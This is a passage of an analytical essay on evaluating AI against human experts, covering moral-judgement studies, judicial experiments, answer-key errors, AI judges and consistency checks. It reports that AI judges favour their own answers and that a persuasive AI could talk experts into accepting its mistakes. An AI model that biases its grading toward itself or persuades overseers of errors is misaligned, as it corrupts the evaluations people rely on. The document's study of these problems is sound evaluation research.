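One standard is agreement with experts, but ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole ethical frameworks. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts. It needed one answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. By this standard, AI also can't outperform the experts, because every disagreement with them counts as an error.

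Agreement with the public has similar problems, and can look closer than it is. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with ratings from 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the average human ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. A high correlation shows only that the models and people ranked the situations similarly. In law, though, public opinion is sometimes close to the right standard, because courts ask what a "reasonable person" would think or do. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that chatbots came close to people's judgements on such questions but also showed "worrisome trends".

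When experts disagree on the answer, researchers can ask people to rate the AI's reasons, though this may reward good writing, or they can test whether the AI treats equivalent cases alike. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two models 1,000 times whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill fewer people. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time. In the rest of its responses, it mostly avoided a clear answer. OpenAI's o1-mini was far more consistent, saying yes 99.2% of the time, but this doesn't show that yes is the right answer.

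Two AI systems can contradict each other even when both would score high on a consistency test. Vanderbilt Law School describes an experiment in which researchers asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 always recommended breaking the contract, while Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it 3.9% of the time.

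Inconsistency isn't always a serious fault. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed their verdicts on reworded dilemmas more often when they had already wavered on the original wording. People waver on close cases too. Unusual consistency may even be a bad sign. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that models reasoned at almost the same level of moral development across six dilemmas, with a correlation above 0.90, compared with well below 0.60 for people. The paper interprets the human variation as sensitivity to context, though some of it could be noise.

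A sensitivity test changes one fact and checks whether the verdict changes when it should. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite a finding that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The weakness of such tests is that somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, and people may disagree about exactly that.

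The last candidate is whether people still endorse a judgement after hearing the objections and thinking it over. Philosophers test their own views in a similar way, but it is slow, and an AI as persuasive as those in the debate experiments could get people to endorse a bad judgement.

### Blind ratings of moral explanations

Most claims that AI is morally superior rely on ratings. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test. The researchers asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten actions were or weren't wrong. Half the actions were harmful, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and half only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers picked the best student explanation for each action and kept GPT-4's first answers to the same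 questions, limited to 600 characters.

A broadly representative sample of 286 American adults compared the explanations in pairs on ten qualities. Nobody had told them that an AI was involved, and only seven guessed that some of the authors weren't human. They rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy than the human ones, and their author as more virtuous. Ratings of compassion did not differ significantly.

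Aharoni and colleagues describe the effect as large (*r* = 0.64), but this figure reflects how consistently raters leaned towards the AI, and the lean itself was modest. On the average quality, the typical rater chose the AI's explanation 1.4 more times out of ten than the human one. Counting ties as half, that is a win rate of

50% + (1.4 / 20) ≈ 57%.

The win rate was about 65% for intelligence and 56% for virtue.

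When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, the typical participant identified it in seven pairs out of ten. People can therefore recognise AI text when asked to look for it without having suspected it earlier, so participants in such a test may still have been unaware of the source when they judged the explanations. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the AI's higher quality may have made it recognisable, while participants mostly mentioned word choice and length. The AI's explanations averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the AI's apparent superiority to style.

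The study compared GPT-4 with the best of one introductory class, on questions most people find easy, such as whether armed robbery is wrong. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could explain familiar moral views in a way that people liked, but it is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would handle a hard case.

### A newspaper's ethicist

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) used harder cases and a much stronger opponent in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. In their first study, raters judged a GPT model's moral explanations slightly better than those of ordinary people. The second study compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The Decoder reports that 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice more morally correct,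 trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

The raters could often tell which advice was the AI's. If they recognised it while rating, this may have reduced GPT-4o's lead, because people usually rate text lower when they think an AI wrote it.

According to Scientific American, an early version of the paper said that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The title of the published version claims only *perceived* expertise, which is all the ratings can support. The raters were members of the public recruited online. Someone who doesn't know how to resolve a dilemma can't judge whether the advice resolves it, only whether it sounds wise. When such a rater marks advice as "correct", they may just have agreed with it already. An AI that clearly expresses the popular view would then get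 higher ratings than an ethicist who gives an unpopular answer for good reasons, much as flattery raises the ratings of personal advice.

The column is also an odd sample of an ethicist's skill, since Appiah wrote it for newspaper readers, not these raters. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) had compared GPT-4's advice with the same column's by asking how useful it seemed. They acknowledge that it isn't clear what makes advice useful.

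In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), law professors judged answers to students' questions about contract law. They preferred the AI's answers to those of other professors, and flagged 3.53% of the AI's answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers. This is better evidence of expertise than a public vote, because the raters knew the subject and largely shared the same standards. But students' questions about contract law usually have accepted answers, while a panel of ethicists judging a real moral dilemma might not share a standard.

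### Scoring the reasons and not the verdict

*MoReBench* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by scoring answers on the considerations they take into account. Philosophers wrote a checklist of ten to thirty criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each one. People who disagree about what to do can still agree on whether an answer considered, for example, the effect on a child. Two human experts who graded the same answers agreed well (kappa 0.75). Leading models met only about 60 to 75% of the weighted criteria, which looked like a poor result.

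Zhu and Lazar re-examined it in June 2026. They first had the models write a checklist for a dilemma, as the philosophers had done, and measured how much of the philosophers' checklist each model's covered. The table shows some of the results for 100 dilemmas.

| Model | Score for answering the dilemma | Share of the philosophers' checklist covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
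| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B (small) | 54.1% | 85.7% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models could identify most of the relevant considerations but left some out of their open-ended answers. That seems right, but the small models' results suggest that listing considerations is easy. Llama 3.1 8B covered more of the philosophers' checklist than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, yet scored 18 points lower when answering the dilemma. A long list can also score well on coverage because the measure has no penalty for irrelevant considerations.

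Zhu and Lazar next counted the considerations that appeared on only one side. They found 5,748 that only the models had included and 2,542 that only the philosophers had, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. Most of the surplus concerned how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or admitting uncertainty. The totals were nearly even for considerations about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of a person's role, with 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' extra material may not count as moral considerations.

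Finally, they rewrote the philosophers' criteria. Under *MoReBench*'s own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged 44% of the criteria too specific and proposed more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria seem unfair because they combined several requirements or required a particular wording. But making criteria more general will raise almost any answer's score, and here AI models decided which criteria to loosen. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. These scores are so close that the rewrite may have removed the requirements that take skill to meet, such as noticing the one detail that makes a case unusual.

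Neither version shows whether the models reason better than people, because no philosopher answered the dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar say that without a human baseline, a score of 60% could be below, equal to or above human level. This baseline would be fairly cheap to collect. Philosophers who had not seen the checklists could answer a sample of the dilemmas, and graders could score their answers together with the models'.

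### Federal judges and a war-crimes appeal

Legal judgement has better human baselines, because sitting judges have taken part in experiments. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. The appeal closely follows a real case about a general convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting an allied army. The legal question is whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

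The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a precedent requiring specific direction, which favored overturning the conviction, and half received one that did not require it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His character had no bearing on the legal question. The informative cases were those where precedent and sympathy favored opposite outcomes.

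The judges gave precedent less weight than the law required and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. The students mostly followed precedent. GPT-4o behaved like the students, and other models gave broadly similar results. GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcome of the real appeal, but memory can't explain why its decisions followed whichever precedent it received.

Attempts to make GPT-4o more like a judge also failed. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the two researchers edited, reports that GPT-4o dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant even when the prompt told it to consider sympathy.

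### An ordinary car accident

A war-crimes appeal is far from most judges' normal work, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann that used a routine dispute. A passenger injured in a car crash is owed $750,000 for pain and suffering. Kansas law would cap this at $250,000, Nebraska has no cap, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. A judge in Wyoming must follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A judge in South Dakota follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived.

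The 61 federal judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so every time, although some older models did slightly worse than the judges. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

With 61 decisions, the 95% interval for the judges runs from about 39% to 65%, so their accuracy can't be distinguished from a coin toss. Because each judge decided only one version of the case, the result can't show that a typical judge gets half of such cases wrong, or what share of judges GPT-5 outperforms. It supports the claim that GPT-5 followed the law more reliably than federal judges as a group, under a 50-minute limit and on one kind of dispute.

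### Better judges or worse ones

Legal formalists think a judge should apply the law as it stands. People in the same legal position should get the same result, and a defendant's charm should not affect whether he is guilty. By this standard, the AI did better in both experiments, and its resistance to sympathy is a strength that most judges lack.

Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and the likely consequences of a ruling, and many think they should. A judge may see that applying the law strictly would produce an injustice that lawmakers did not foresee. If departing from the law in such cases helps it develop and keep public support, an AI that never does so could do harm. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Posner pointed out that the AI behaved like law students and asked, "Would you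 want law students to be judges?" He thinks models learn the "official story" from published opinions, in which judges explain their decisions as applications of the law, whatever their real reasons.

Judges are surely better than students overall, but this doesn't show that being swayed by sympathy is one of the reasons. The two defendants in the war-crimes case also differed in nationality, so some of the apparent mercy could have been a reaction to whether the defendant was a Croat or a Serb.

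The car accident case gives realists even less support. Sympathy didn't explain the judges' departures from the law, which looked close to random, and Posner said in the lecture that some judges made factual or legal errors. At least some of the departures were probably mistakes. Realists can reply that South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, but if half the judges had South Dakota cases, discretion could explain all the departures only if about 96% of those judges had rejected the expected answer.

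Both experiments needed a legally correct outcome to score against, so they provide little evidence about cases where the law does not determine the answer. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) describes three kinds: new situations that the law did not anticipate, settled facts that could fall on either side of a vague standard, and conflicts between values that have no common measure. People most want a wise judge in these cases, and following the law more strictly does not help decide them.

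A better experiment couldn't settle which theory is right either. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues, in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), that anyone who says AI improves judging already assumes an ideal of good judging. Her own ideal includes human virtues as well as legal knowledge, and neither experiment was designed to measure those virtues. Realists could still test part of their case by stating in advance which facts ought to influence a judge, and in which direction, and then checking whether experienced judges respond to those facts more reliably than the AI does.

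## Testing an AI whose work its judges cannot reliably grade

The people marking a question may not know the right answer. If an AI spots a tumour that no radiologist can see, a panel of radiologists will count its answer as a false alarm. Graders' mistakes limit what any score can show, and they are a particular problem for claims that AI is better than experts, because graders can mistake an answer better than their own for an error.

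### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose experts label 100 scans as showing cancer or not, and 80 of their labels are right. One AI system is always right. Another has learned from expert labels and picked up the experts' habitual mistakes.

| | Right on the 80 correctly labelled scans | Right on the 20 mislabelled scans | True accuracy | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
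| Imitator | 72 | 5 | 77% | 87% |

The perfect system loses a mark on every mislabelled scan. The imitator repeats 15 of the experts' 20 mistakes and gains a mark each time, so it wins by seven points despite being less accurate than the experts themselves. In general,

score = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*e*,

where *a* is the share of labels that are right, *c* is the share of correctly labelled questions that the system gets right, and *e* is the share of mislabelled questions on which it repeats the mistake. Having several experts vote on each label would help, but not with mistakes that most of them share, and those are probably the easiest for an AI to learn.

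In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, on average, in ten widely used test sets. On mislabelled pictures, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models, but the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change the models' overall ranking, because there were too few errors. Wrong labels could have a larger effect on judgement tasks, where experts often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) puts physicians' disagreement at about 22.5% on a test of medical chatbots, and warns that a model may lose marks just for agreeing with the minority.

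An answer key can also be correct but incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading against reference answers wrongly passed 5 of 624 answers and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references left out other correct answers. An AI that knows more than the people who wrote the key will probably lose more marks this way.

### Leads where people disagree

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that computers can compare meanings. The tasks included naming the emotion in a message, grouping research papers by subject and ordering search results. The best model averaged 80.1 and the people 77.6. On 14 of 26 combinations of task and language, models scored outside the margin of error around the human score, often where the human annotators agreed poorly.

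On the paper-grouping task, the two annotators agreed no more often than they would by chance, and people scored only 49.2. They may have grouped the papers in sensible ways that differed from the answer key. El Assadi and colleagues suggest that models look superhuman on such tasks because they reproduce patterns in the labels. The models' lead in ordering search results is more convincing (96.4 for the best model, 87.2 for people) because the annotators agreed well on that task. But each English task had only two annotators and the tasks in other languages had one, so the study gives only a rough idea of how much people disagree.

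A researcher can check for this problem by reporting results separately for questions people agree on and questions they don't, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends for AI judges of software work. If the AI leads only on the contested questions, it may just be better at guessing the answer key.

### Physicians and AI judges marking the same answers

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to medical answers in seven published studies. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models, and some had appeared in the Boston emergency-department study of o1. AI judges then scored the same answers using the same marking guides.

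| Task | Physicians' agreement with one another | Best of three leading AI judges' agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency records | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The last column overstates how well the AI judges did, because it shows only the best one for each task, chosen after the results were known. On the landmark cases, GPT-5 agreed with the physicians on only 30% of answers and Claude on 28%. Gemini gave the answers an average mark of 74%, the same as the physicians did, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%.

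A harsh judge does little to distort a comparison between people and AI if it is equally harsh to both. But if a researcher compared a new model's answers, marked by GPT-5, with human answers that physicians had marked years earlier, the difference in judges would give the humans an advantage of about 15 points.

Buckley and colleagues trained a small open model, PrecepTron, on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task to bring AI grading closer to physicians' grading. Its agreement with physicians rose from 46% to 61% on the landmark cases and from 82% to 92% on the difficult published ones. It also reproduced the main findings of five studies without new human grading. Using PrecepTron makes grading cheaper and easier to repeat, but the model has learned one panel's preferences, including any mistakes the panel makes consistently.

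Marking can be reliable and still give a lot of credit for informed guessing if it accepts any of ten diagnoses. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the opening of each of 50 difficult cases, at most about 40 words from descriptions that typically run to 1,080. GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis among ten possibilities in 42% of the cases, but put it first in only 12%.

### Known faults of AI judges

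The best-documented fault is a preference for the judge's own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 real questions from American physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, they calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

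The answer is the same in both terms, so its quality cancels out. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A simple win rate would have been misleading, because Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals', but the panel as a whole also ranked it first, and its bias was 0.97 places. Hiding the names does little to reduce this bias, since revealing them changed the average by less than a tenth of a place.

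Clear criteria don't stop AI judges from favouring their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used programming tests on which software could check every verdict. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models, although such errors were rare and 97% of its verdicts were right. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference on the four medical tasks where they tested for it. The judging format may explain the difference, since Pombal and colleagues found a much stronger bias when a judge compared two answers directly.

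AI judges may prefer AI writing in general, which would be a more serious problem for comparisons between AI and people. Ansari and colleagues cite a study of medical answers in which this preference depended largely on length and wording. In that study, long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models preferred their own output to better human work in Epoch AI's tests on its own work.

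Other faults of AI judges have changed with newer models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that swapping the order of two answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, beyond what chance would explain, and at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026. The newer judges also penalised padding, which one of the older ones had rewarded. Ansari and colleagues found that answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, but longer answers may also have contained more useful information.

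Emotional tone still sways the newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested this with mathematics and science questions, where being swayed by tone is plainly a fault. In a comforting message, though, tone is part of what the judge should assess, so researchers can't simply remove its influence.

Using a judge from another developer avoids direct self-preference, and asking for a verdict in both orders exposes order effects. King and Worthington did both when GPT-5.5 judged Claude's reviews. A larger panel also helps, but none of these precautions removes a preference for AI prose that all the judges share, because AI judges can make the same mistake. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models all gave full marks to 13 answers that a human marker had given zero.

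The third precaution is to compare the judge's marks with human ones. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) warn against relying on correlation, because a judge that always marks too low can still rank answers as people do. Of the 54 AI judges they tested on 1,994 answers, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human marks, but only 27 of those agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another.

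Those judges had a reference answer. Without one, an AI judge may be least accurate on the questions where researchers most need it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that a model judged less accurately on questions where it could not improve the answer itself.

### Methods that do not need a better judge

**Waiting for outcomes** grades the AI by what happens rather than by the judges' opinions, as forecast scoring does. In Manheim's example of a cancer that only an AI can see, the patient may develop a visible tumour a year later, which would show that the "false alarm" was a correct diagnosis. But somebody has to follow up the patients whom the AI flagged and the doctors cleared, and Manheim thinks this is unlikely to happen. Waiting also can't test a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime if a court jails the suspect.

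**Head-to-head contests** can measure a lead of any size. Under the Elo system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

points per game. For the best human against the best programs, *D* is about 860, so the human would expect less than one point from 100 games. Few judgement tasks have a rule that decides the winner, however. If experts choose the winner, their mistakes matter again, though comparing two answers may be easier than giving each a mark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used AI judges to compare models in pairs, and found that its predictions did not depend much on which of three strong models was the judge.

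**Logical consistency checks** can expose errors even when no one knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses questions whose right answers must be related in a known way. For example, Argentina can't be more likely to win the World Cup than to survive the group stage. If an AI's forecasts break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't show which. The table gives the share of tests on which GPT-4 broke a rule badly (by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

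| Rule | GPT-4's serious violations |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 100% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can only move one way, such as the 100-metre world record | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 58.8% |

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do much better. Training an AI to pass one check may not make it more consistent overall. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose to 17.3%.

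These checks are useful in law, where experts may disagree about the right decision. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after altering their criminal records. In 78 cases, it refused bail on the original record but approved it on a worse one, which is inconsistent under any reasonable theory of bail.

An AI can pass these checks without being good, though. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes/no question satisfies all the probability rules in the table without knowing anything about the questions. An AI can also fail the checks and still outperform people. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, but Fluri and colleagues found that its evaluation sometimes changed when they rotated or mirrored a board without pawns, which can't affect who is winning. The change exceeded 0.5, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win),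 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions.

**Checking single claims** lets graders assess parts of an answer when they can't assess the whole. An editor who can't tell whether a review is wise can still check its claim that the manuscript lacks a calibration. This measures accuracy, but an answer containing only true statements can still omit the decisive fact or give it too little weight.

Graders may also disagree about what counts as an error. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-mark 40 proofs on which a human and three AI judges had disagreed. Without seeing the earlier marks, it agreed with the AI judges in 45% of cases and with the human in the rest. Some disagreements were about convention, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

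**Letting experts revise their verdicts** can reveal a good answer they first marked wrong. They would grade the work, read the arguments for their own verdict and for the AI's, and grade again. But in *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They revised 17% of their ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong.

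Revision is more useful than those totals suggest, because the direction of the changes matters. Where the AI was right, experts adopted its view in 16% of all ratings. Where it was wrong, they adopted its error in about 3.6% of all ratings (17% of the 21% they revised). Moving towards the AI's view was therefore some evidence that it was right, and not moving was weak evidence that it was wrong. A more persuasive AI could talk experts into its mistakes, so they need to hear an equally persuasive case for the other side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a version of this in which weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones, but human experts might respond differently.

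### Can tests show how far an AI exceeds experts?

Manheim argues that tests built on expert answers can't show that an AI outperforms the experts, and gives the example of a test for chess programs, designed in 1970, in which grandmasters grade each move. For decades, the grades would rank the programs correctly. By the late 1990s, the test would begin to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the winning ones. Ten years later, the grades would be meaningless. A grandmaster who lost to a program couldn't necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly better.

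The history of chess supports the argument about grading moves but also shows a way around it, because games between programs still have winners. Manheim says these results are how we know that programs did not pull far ahead of the best humans until about a decade after Deep Blue. Manheim also expected mathematics to be an exception, because people can check a proof they couldn't have found, and AI has since confirmed this by solving a Millennium Prize Problem.

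Forecasting tests do not need expert answers either, because events determine the score, but chance limits how far one forecaster can lead another. If every question had a true probability of either 10% or 90%, even a perfect forecaster would have an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The superforecasters' index on ForecastBench is equivalent to about 0.097, so on such questions an AI could expect to beat a score like theirs by at most 0.007. Nobody knows the true probabilities of real questions, or therefore how much room for improvement remains. A tie between AI and superforecasters could mean that they are equally skilled, or that the questions leave little room to do better.

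Manheim's argument is strongest against fixed answer keys. Experts who grade finished work can sometimes recognise that it is better than their own, as the former journal editors did when they preferred the AI reviews. Their votes can support a claim that the AI is better, but give little idea of how much better. The votes also become unreliable once the work is good for reasons the experts can't follow.

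Medical treatment is the hardest case. Manheim imagines an AI recommending a drug that doctors believe is harmful but that would work better than their own choice. The doctors would reject the advice, so no outcome would show that it was right. Researchers could randomly assign patients to the AI's plan or the doctor's, but normally only where doctors consider both plans acceptable. The trial would therefore exclude cases like Manheim's, in which doctors wrongly believe the better treatment is harmful.
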